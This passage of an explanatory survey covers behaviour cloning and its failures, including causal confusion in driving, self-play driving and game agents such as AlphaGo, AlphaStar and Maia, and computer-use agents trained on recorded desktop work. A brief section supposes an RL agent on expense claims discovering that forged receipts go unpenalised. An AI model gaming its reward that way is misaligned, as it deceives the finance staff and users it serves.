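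Codevilla and colleagues blame dataset bias. Most driving is routine, so extra hours add many examples of cruising and waiting but few of reacting to something unusual. All 100 hours came from the same town and program. The clones even reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the recordings. With the extra data, the share of traffic lights that the clone crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in familiar conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

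One remedy was to train the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushed it to rely on visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead, rather than on the speedometer. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

Chance in training also had a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model on the same data 12 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. By their estimate, success in dense traffic could vary by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduced the variation to 4% on empty streets but only to 38% in dense traffic. One model tended to run into the back of other cars, while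 another that differed only in its seed kept stopping for no reason. A comparison between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence, including in studies that report a benefit from a new method.

The starting weights also affected whether extra data helped. Among the clones without ImageNet pretraining, those trained on 100 hours of driving did best, although they did worse than a pretrained clone with less data. The safer conclusion is that more of the same data can strengthen a clone's reliance on a false cue, not that more driving data generally harms a clone.

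### Repeating the last action

A clone can make this mistake even without a speedometer. Giving it several recent images should help, because they show how fast the car ahead is moving and a single image doesn't. But the clone can also use those images to work out what the driver just did and repeat it. If a driver waits through a hundred frames at a red light and then accelerates for a hundred, a policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong on just one frame, yet if it controlled a stationary car, it would never start moving.

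Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe this as the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the demonstrator's successive actions are much alike and the agent can recover the previous action from what it sees. A higher frame rate makes successive actions even more alike. At a hundred frames per second, the brake-light policy would still make two errors per minute, but out of 6,000 frames.

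Wen and colleagues used driving only as an example and ran their tests on six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities so that the clones needed to look at earlier positions. To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' on all six tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of that for the demonstrator. Clones that repeated themselves more also tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept making the same movement, and some clones of a running robot never started to run.

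Their remedy trains the policy against a second network, which learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of what it has seen. The policy learns to prevent this by leaving that information out of the summary. Some of the information should stay, because the previous action is a good guide to the next one. The second network therefore also receives the next action, so the policy gains nothing by removing information that the two actions share. A further penalty discourages the policy from keeping any information it doesn't need.

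On the walking robot, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the demonstrator's 2,428. On Hopper, a version without the further penalty was more than ten times worse than the ordinary clone at predicting the demonstrator's held-out actions, but it earned more than twice the reward. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would pick the policy that earned less.

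The method gave no significant improvement when the policies worked from images, as most driving agents do. It also performed worse than DAgger on most tasks when DAgger could query the demonstrator at least a thousand times.

Agents can still benefit from seeing the past. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, clones that saw two time steps did better than clones that saw one on five of six tasks, and memory greatly helped Mandlekar and colleagues' robot policies. A history contains both useful information and the shortcut, and which has more effect depends on the task and the learner.

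### When the driver knows more than the agent

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian was visible in the recordings. A policy that responds to the pedestrian can be right on all 600 frames, so it has a slightly lower loss than one that responds to the light. With enough data and a capable network, training should eventually produce the policy that responds to the pedestrian.

Now suppose that the windscreen pillar hides the pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver. Nothing in the recording predicts when the driver will start to brake, so the best prediction is that the driver will keep doing the same thing, with a small probability of a change. The shortcut is now the correct answer, and collecting more data of the same kind only reinforces it.

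*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the unseen hazard as a hidden confounder, meaning that it causes both the braking and the brake light but the learner never observes it. The paper separates hidden causes that the demonstrator can see from those that nobody can. Human drivers respond to many of the first kind, such as a siren, a glance from a cyclist, or the memory that children come out of a particular school at three o'clock.

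This could also explain part of the failure Codevilla and colleagues saw. Their demonstrator used the positions of all nearby vehicles, while their clone had one image instead. Some of the demonstrator's decisions to stop or go may have had no visible cause in the image, which would make the speedometer a relatively better guide. They didn't test this by giving the clone the same information as the demonstrator.

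An extra sensor can reveal some hidden causes. Another option is to train the planner with full information and then teach the camera network to give it suitable input, which is how *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes an earlier method called DriveAdapter. But the camera network can't supply information the camera never recorded. In those cases the agent needs a policy that accounts for what it can't see, such as slowing down near parked vans, and a driver who could see past the van may never have demonstrated that.

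### Whether scale cures it

The best recent evidence that scale helps comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Pixels2Play on more than 8,300 hours of human play in many 3D games. The model takes the screen and its own past actions as input, and outputs keyboard and mouse actions 20 times per second. At that rate, copying the last action is a very easy shortcut. Yue and colleagues kept past actions in the input because this made the play look more human, with the model holding a key down over several frames as people do.

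They saw pronounced causal confusion when they trained on little data and had the main network predict key presses and mouse movements directly. The confusion was much milder when they used more data and added a small network, the action decoder, to turn the main network's output into those actions. They then varied the model from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and the data from 6% of the collection to all of it. Larger models trained on more data relied more consistently on the things in the game that should matter. A toy problem showed the same trend with more data and deeper networks.

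Play itself improved less regularly with model size. In a hovercraft race that the researchers built for testing, the four models took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, from smallest to largest. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored highest, at 37 against 24 for the smallest, but the second smallest scored only 21. Each figure is an average of three attempts. Larger models also react more slowly on the same hardware. The recordings included a few corrections, less than 1% of the total, by people who took over when the model got stuck, so even this clone had some help with unfamiliar situations.

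These findings contradict the driving results less than they seem to. Codevilla and colleagues added more hours from one town, while Yue and colleagues added hours from many people and games. A varied collection contains more situations in which the false cue and the true cause don't match, and an agent learns to tell them apart from those situations. Yue and colleagues recommend scaling the diversity of data as well as its amount. Nobody in these studies tested this for driving by holding the number of hours fixed and varying only the number of towns and drivers.

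Diversity also has limits. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a set-up where the network can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input. No amount of data removes that shortcut because, as with the hidden pedestrian, copying is the exact solution to the training problem. The paper describes causal confusion as a standing hazard of imitation learning that researchers have met under many names and fixed one case at a time. Its examples include robot policies that tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The paper's general remedy is to query the demonstrator during practice, as DAgger does, which it describes as expensive.

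Scale is therefore a promising remedy when the data are varied and the agent can see the true cause, but a poor one when it can't.

### Adding penalties to road data

Researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, report in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) that plain cloning wasn't enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples of real driving. They had already made the task easier than driving from raw images by using separate systems to interpret the sensors and to carry out the planned path.

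Careful drivers don't provide examples of trouble, so Bansal and colleagues created some by altering the recordings to move the car from where the driver had put it. They also added terms to the loss that penalised undesirable events, such as collisions, and encouraged progress. To stop the network from extending the car's past motion, they hid that motion at random during training. The model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

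Hiding the past at random is a simple remedy, but it doesn't always carry over to other problems. It helped on both control tasks but only one of the three Atari games in de Haan and colleagues' tests, and it made the clone worse on five of six robots in Wen and colleagues' tests. Bansal and colleagues' penalties change training more fundamentally because they put back part of the missing reward.

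Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took that further, also at Waymo, by combining cloning with RL. They used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

(expected total reward) + λ × (average log probability of the drivers' actions)

where λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward covers only safety. It falls when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road. Lu and colleagues left everything else about good driving to the imitation term. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, and in unfamiliar ones the reward does most of the work.

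They compared it with three alternatives: a plain clone, RL without imitation, and MGAIL, which trains in the simulator to make its driving resemble the recordings but receives no reward for safety. A classifier trained on human labels estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove it. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the car hit something or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10%.

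| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (practice, no reward) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC (imitation and RL) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues' headline figure is a 38% reduction in failures, which is the drop from 4.21% to 2.59% on the hardest 1%. Compared with the plain clone, the reduction there is 55%. The advantage over MGAIL shrinks to about 20% on the hardest half, and on all segments MGAIL failed slightly less often, though that difference is within the variation between three training runs. (The full test set came from a different period than the graded sets, which may be why it doesn't look easier than the hardest half.)

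In the first column, practice without a reward removed 1.58 percentage points of failures, and the step to BC-SAC removed another 1.62. So about half of the gain on the hardest segments came without telling the agent what a collision is, though this split is rough because the methods also differ in other ways. The human drivers presumably hardly ever crashed in these segments, so by this measure nearly all of the clone's failures belong to the copying gap.

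BC-SAC was safer but covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, and covering less distance gives a policy fewer chances to hit something. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety. RL alone did much worse, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration, because a reward for safety provides little information about how to drive.

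The simulator probably counted some failures unfairly, because other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the agent did. If the agent slowed down where the human had not, a car behind would drive into it. In a sample of 40 failures by each method, 15 of BC-SAC's were of this kind and 6 of MGAIL's. BC-SAC had fewer scrapes along the side of another object (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But BC-SAC, whose reward contained no traffic rules, had 7 collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, while MGAIL had none.

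Choosing which recordings to use mattered about as much as adding RL. On the hardest 1% of segments, the plain clone failed 9.74% of the time when trained on all 6.4 million segments and 5.79% when trained on 400,000 difficult ones. This supports the idea that a clone learns rare reactions less well when most of its training data is routine driving. Narrowing the training data further, to only the hardest 1%, raised the failure rate to 7.66%.

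### Driving without human examples

A developer could try to avoid copied habits and false cues by training without human recordings. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One small network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time, and learned by RL from all their experiences. It drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

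The agents were rewarded for reaching their destinations and staying in their lanes, and penalized for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. The size of each reward and penalty varied randomly between agents, and each agent received its own values as input. As a result, some drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and every agent had to drive among neighbours whose intentions it couldn't observe.

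The trained policy then beat the best previous results on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without any training on them. Two of these are built from recordings of real traffic. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the car already overlapped something when the scenario started.

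This shows that a policy can drive well in simulated traffic without human demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that imitation had held the earlier systems back. Engineers had designed some of the rival planners by hand rather than training them to imitate people, and GIGAFLOW's policy had vastly more practice than any of them. It also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it never had to interpret a camera image.

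In a separate long test, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two numbers aren't comparable, because all other road users in the simulation were copies of the same policy, set to put safety first. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

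Agents that learn only from one another can also settle on conventions that people don't share. Two self-taught cars might always pass each other smoothly at a narrow bridge by following a rule that no human driver would guess. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) raises this problem and adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play training. GIGAFLOW's policy was fairly human-like on a standard test of realism, outscoring several models trained to predict human drivers, but that test doesn't measure how well the policy and people would coordinate on the road.

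Another approach keeps the practice but has agents learn from a teacher again. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents to drive from simulated camera images among copies of themselves, using a method based on DAgger instead of RL. It argues that self-play helps because the mix of situations keeps changing as the agents improve, so they meet dangerous interactions that hardly ever appear in human driving logs.

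### Tesla and the rolling stop

Tesla's best-documented rolling stops came from rules its engineers wrote on purpose, not from imitation, although the company is a popular example of one whose cars learned a bad habit from people. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States that had a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the recall report, a feature let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if several conditions held, including that it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

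The claim about imitation concerns Tesla's later driving software, from version 12 on, which reached ordinary customers in 2024. In it, Tesla replaced much of its hand-written code with a neural network trained on video from customers' cars. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes an early form of this system and reports that more than 95% of people creep through stop signs. If that is right, a system that copied typical drivers perfectly would creep through about 95% of the time, and one that always took the most likely action would never stop fully.

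Isaacson reports, however, that people graded the clips and that Tesla trained on those in which the driver had handled the situation well, rather than on typical driving. That should remove reckless driving. It would remove rolling stops only if the graders counted them as faults, and a smooth, slow roll through an empty junction can look like skilled driving.

The explanation is plausible, and the theory of cloning predicts it, but an owner's video of a rolling stop shows only that the car failed to stop fully. The network might have copied the habit, misjudged where the stop line was, or failed to detect the sign. Engineers might also have added a rule or a reward that tolerates low speeds. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, opened an investigation after reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.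 Such reports can also show that a system drives unlawfully without showing why.

Tesla could get better evidence by training the same network once on its usual clips and once with every rolling stop removed, then counting full stops at the same junctions. Outsiders could look for weaker evidence by checking whether the software rolls through stops more often where local drivers do. They would need to account for visibility, because a clear view of the junction makes both people and software more likely to roll, even if the software didn't learn the habit from people.

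## Game records: agents trained on human play, compared with agents that practised

Online game servers hold records of millions of complete games, each with an exact result. Researchers can use these records to measure how closely an agent copies people, how well it plays, and how both change once it starts to practise. The best-known cases date from 2016 to 2022.

### Go

In 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. To build it, Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to copy human moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). On positions held back from training, the network picked the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions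 of itself, with a reward for winning. After this practice, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

The full program also looked ahead with a tree search, in which one network proposed moves to examine and another, the value network, estimated who was winning. Although the practised network was stronger, the clone was better at proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

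The value network needed self-play games because there were too few human games, not because people play Go badly. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner, so a value network trained on the human records memorised whole games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

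In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, did without human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. For each move of its practice games, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found stronger moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave to it. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. The search relies on the network, so the demonstrator gets better whenever the network does.

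For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. It also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

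So a network can be worse at predicting human moves and much better at Go. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human mistakes, though. The KGS games were mostly between amateurs, and the self-taught network had 4.9 million games to learn from. Its training positions also came with a probability for every move, while human records contain only the move played.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. With further training it came to prefer variations that nobody had known, so it could not have learned them from human games.

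### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and control hundreds of units in real time, seeing only part of the map. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described AlphaStar, another DeepMind agent, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained it to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. Then they fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200.

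The clone reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. This was strong for pure imitation, but only about 200 points above the weakest players in the recordings and 2,500 below the players used for fine-tuning. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the clone's failure to fully reproduce the play it was trained on, and recordings of even better players would probably not have helped much.

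The agents then practised for 44 days. They were rewarded for the result of each game, and the main agents were sometimes also rewarded for following a strategy taken from human games. Agents in simple self-play can cycle between strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore set up a league in which the main agents played against many past versions of one another, while other agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The final agents were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the game's three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. Practice brought AlphaStar to roughly the level of its best demonstrators, but not clearly beyond it.

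A smaller experiment used one map and one race to measure what the human recordings contributed. A program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (RL from scratch) | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone's action probabilities | 1,400 |
| The same, with an added reward for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

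RL added 84 points when it only started from the clone, and far more when the agent also stayed close to human play throughout. An agent that already fights well on the ground will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so ordinary RL would drop aircraft before the agent learned to use them. The penalty and the added reward keep the agent trying such strategies long enough to get good at them.

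### Minecraft

Minecraft players have posted huge numbers of videos, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and used about 2,000 hours of this to train a model that labels video with the player's actions. The model sees the frames before and after each action, which makes identifying the action much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of web video, then trained an agent to imitate the labelled play.

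The clone could chop down trees and occasionally made a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. But the videos show people doing many different things, and nobody had told the clone to make tables. After fine-tuning on ten-minute recordings of people building a house, it made 213 times as many. If the baseline is 0.19, that is about 40 an hour, far more than any player needs, so these rates are a poor measure of skill. A better sign of progress is that the fine-tuned clone also made wooden and stone tools, which the original never did.

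The original clone's play stopped improving about a third of the way through its training, but later versions kept producing better agents after fine-tuning. An imitator may therefore still be learning when its score is flat, because some of what it learns may only show after further training.

Baker and colleagues then used RL to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. The best agent had first been fine-tuned on videos of the early game. It practised for about 1.3 million attempts, or more than 20 years of game time.

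| | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players with the same goal | 57% | 15% | 12% |
| Agent after cloning and RL | over 80% | almost 20% | 2.5% |

The agent outperformed people on the first two items. But it made a pickaxe after only about one in eight of its diamond finds, compared with four in five for people. This may be because it reached that step too rarely to get much practice.

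As in StarCraft, the agent needed a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 attempts, probably because the agent lost skills it had copied before it reached the stage of the game where those skills would earn a reward.

### Copied mistakes in chess

McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, set out to reproduce human mistakes, which most developers consider a nuisance. Chess sites let people practise against weakened engines, usually ones limited in how many moves ahead they look. These engines are easier to beat, but their mistakes differ from those people make. A program that can predict where players of a certain level go wrong could be a better practice partner, and could warn them about positions they are likely to misjudge.

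Their program, Maia, is a family of nine networks. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Given a position and the six previous moves by each side, a network outputs the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead. The table shows the player rating at which each of five networks matched human moves most often.

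| Training band | Band it matched best | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

In the same rating bands, the conventional engine Stockfish matched at most about 41% of human moves. Leela, an open-source program that learned from self-play, reached 46%. Players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, so a program that predicts a single move can't get close to 100%, and a score near 50% doesn't mean that half the copying failed.

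Four of these five networks were best at predicting the moves of players slightly stronger than the ones they had copied. Greedy decoding, which removes scattered errors, could explain this, but the researchers didn't test it.

Maia also copied blunders. All the programs matched good moves more often than bad ones, since a good move is often obvious. But even on large mistakes, the Maia networks nearly always matched the human move more often than any version of Leela did. This comparison groups moves by how bad they were, not by the player's rating, so it doesn't show whether the 1100 network makes the same blunders as 1100-rated players.

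A separate network learned to predict when people would blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given the position, the players' ratings and the time left, it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that many people had faced, a similar network, given only the board, predicted whether more than 10% of those people had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time. This suggests that many blunders are shared errors, which greedy decoding can reinforce.

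Later work still uses Maia as a reference point. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the original's separate networks with a single model, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) uses the original as its baseline.

### Adding search without losing the human style

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia look ahead, it matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoided this trade-off in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies in Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages but still need one another's support, so an agent has to anticipate how people will act, which self-play alone may not teach it.

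They first cloned human players, which gives a probability τ(a) for each action a. A search then estimates the action's value, Q(a). The agent uses the policy π that maximises

(average value under π) − λ × (divergence of π from τ)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to human habits. For fixed values, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

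Suppose the clone gives a habitual order a probability of 0.6 and a better one 0.4, and their values are 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. With λ = 1, the agent picks the better order 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, 83% of the time. In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other players do, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for every player over many rounds.

The resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the clone and played substantially better. In chess and Go, search tied to a clone in a similar way improved both prediction of human moves and playing strength. People also look ahead a little, so a small amount of search that stays close to human habits could well predict their moves better than no search, which may explain the apparent conflict with the Maia result.

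This method can correct mistakes that hurt an agent's results while leaving harmless habits almost unchanged, because a harmless habit has about the same value as its alternatives. But it can't choose a move that the clone gives zero probability, and it will rarely choose one that people hardly ever play. It is therefore suited to playing human strategies well, but not to finding new ones like those AlphaGo Zero found.

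### Game agents of 2025 and 2026

Recent agents, such as Pixels2Play, copy play from many games at once. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model purely by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos showed a live picture of the player's controller in a corner of the screen, from which a second model read the button presses.

The researchers hid the controller picture during training because the model could otherwise have read the player's actions off the screen, like a driving agent that brakes when the brake light is on. They also discarded stretches in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because a model trained on the raw recordings was idle too often.

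Without further training, NitroGen completed some of the tasks in each of ten test games. To test what it had learned from other games, the researchers trained a version without one game, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that game. In a 3D action game with 30 hours of recordings, the pretrained version's success rate was 52% higher than the other network's on combat, 25% higher on navigation and 5% higher on tasks specific to that game. Training on other games thus helped most with skills that many games share. These results don't show how far NitroGen is from its human demonstrators, because the experiment compared it only with another network.

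NitroGen processes one frame at a time and can't plan far ahead or follow instructions. Magne and colleagues present it as a foundation for later training, including RL. They also mention Game-TARS (2025), which used 20,000 hours of data, including recordings of paid players and examples of reasoning. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) learns from human demonstrations and can then improve in new games through its own play.

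### Does human data set a ceiling?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, draw a general lesson from this history in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can produce competence in many areas but that, in isolation, it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". One reason is that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Another is that an agent that imitates people inherits their false beliefs. For example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better.

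They extend the argument to rewards. If the reward is an expert's judgment of a plan nobody has tried yet, the agent can't learn strategies the expert undervalues, so RL with such rewards also has a ceiling.

None of the imitation-only agents in these games came close to the best human players, but they weren't always limited by the skill of the humans they copied. AlphaStar's clone played far worse than the best players it had copied, and two of the networks in the rating-capped chess experiment played better than all the players they had learned from.

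Starting from human data also didn't keep agents at human level once they practised. AlphaGo Master learned from human games, then practised with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat top professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but Master also relied on hand-designed features, so the match doesn't show that the human games made it weaker. Silver and Sutton's own example from mathematics, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more. The limit comes from training only to agree with people, and Silver and Sutton's phrase "in isolation" allows for agents that start with human data and then practise.

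Imitation may also have made the practice possible. To collect a log in Minecraft, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that presses it at random half the time has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing so, about one in a billion billion. RL from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably, so it hardly ever reached the later rewards. RL without human games also made little progress in StarCraft. Go is different because even two random players finish their game with a winner, so the agent gets useful feedback from the start.

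Agents can also solve this problem without demonstrations. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at Dota 2, a game of similar complexity to StarCraft, without learning from human games, though Vinyals and colleagues point out that it used hand-designed rewards and simplified some of the rules. DreamerV3, an RL agent from 2023, collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data, but with simpler controls than VPT's. Demonstrations are most valuable when nobody has simplified the controls or broken the task into rewarded steps, as is usual for an agent that operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard.

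### Perfect simulators and clear scores

These games were also unusually well suited to practice. AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go to score its games and to search ahead, and much of its strength came from that search. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at once for each of 12 agents. An agent can't practise this way on real expense claims, because it can't file millions of them with a finance department or take back the ones that go wrong.

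How the agent is scored is just as important. In Go, winning is the whole aim, so an agent that wins in a strange way has done nothing wrong. But the reward for an expense claim might depend on whether the total is correct and not on whether the receipts are real. The more an agent practises against such a reward, the more likely it is to discover that forged receipts aren't penalised.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL agents of this kind did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They propose basing rewards on measured results, such as a student's exam scores or a user's heart rate, and using a network to combine the measurements according to the user's goal and feedback. This is still a proposal, and AlphaProof doesn't test it because a formal proof checker's result is as exact as that of a Go game.

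Computer tasks fall somewhere in between. A developer can copy a virtual machine and reset it after every attempt, but someone still has to write a reliable check for each task.

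## Benchmark studies of agents trained on recordings of people using computers

OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, provides such checks for 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. For each task, one script prepares a virtual machine and another examines the result. In October 2025, an agent completed 72.6% of the tasks, about the same as the 72.36% completed by people, according to *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025). The agent made several attempts at each task and chose among them. Studies of imitation mostly use smaller open models with much lower scores, because researchers can retrain those models on recordings of people and measure the effect.

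### From a screen recording to training data

The largest public collection of recorded desktop work is AgentNet, which Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *OpenCUA* (2025). Over six months, students, contractors and crowd workers recorded 22,625 tasks on their own Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. The average task took 18.6 steps, and the dataset cost about $32,000.

The recording program runs in the background and saves a video of the screen along with every mouse movement and key press. One task can produce thousands of these signals, so software first reduces them to a few actions. It joins consecutive key presses into one "type this text" action, merges small scrolls into one, and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. If a clerk types a hotel's name and clicks "Search", the processed recording contains two actions, regardless of the path the mouse took.

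The software then has to pair each action with the screen the person was responding to. For a click, Wang and colleagues go back to when the mouse began to move, and search backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. In the frame at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is, just as a driving model could learn to brake because the brake light is on.

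This reduction discards most of the timing. If the clerk studies a receipt for forty seconds and then clicks, the training data contain one screen and one click, so the agent doesn't learn to hesitate the way a robot trained by imitation might. It can still learn detours, because the data keep each unnecessary click as an action.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 27,000 trajectories of screens and actions alone, it completed 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks.

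### Adding reasons and leaving out mistakes

To do better, the researchers added written reasoning to every step. They also deliberately accepted recordings with mistakes, because the flawless recordings that earlier projects had asked for contain no examples of recovery. But plain behaviour cloning would teach an agent the mistake along with the recovery.

Wang and colleagues therefore had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, review each recording. In one role, the "reflector", it compares the screens before and after a step and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. In another, the "generator", it writes the reasoning that could have led to the action, given the task, the earlier steps and the reflector's comments on them. Steps that the reflector rejects drop out of the loss, so training minimises

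Σ −m log π(a | s)

where m is 0 for a rejected step and 1 for any other. Suppose a clerk opens an airline's newsletter instead of its receipt, goes back, and opens the receipt. The click on the newsletter has m = 0, so the agent doesn't learn to make it. The step back has m = 1, and its reasoning can mention the wrong click that came before. The agent can then learn to go back after opening the wrong message without learning to open the wrong message.

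Two comparisons tested parts of this recipe on a model with 7 billion parameters. In the first, replacing an earlier, shorter style of reasoning with the reflective kind raised success on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%. In the second, a model trained on a mixture of three formats (the action alone, the action with reasoning, and the action with reasoning and a description of the screen) scored 18.5%, while one trained only on the action with reasoning scored 13.1%. Repeated tests of one finished model differed by about 2 points, so both gains are probably real. But the first comparison changed the length and content of the reasoning throughout, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from leaving mistakes out of the training loss.

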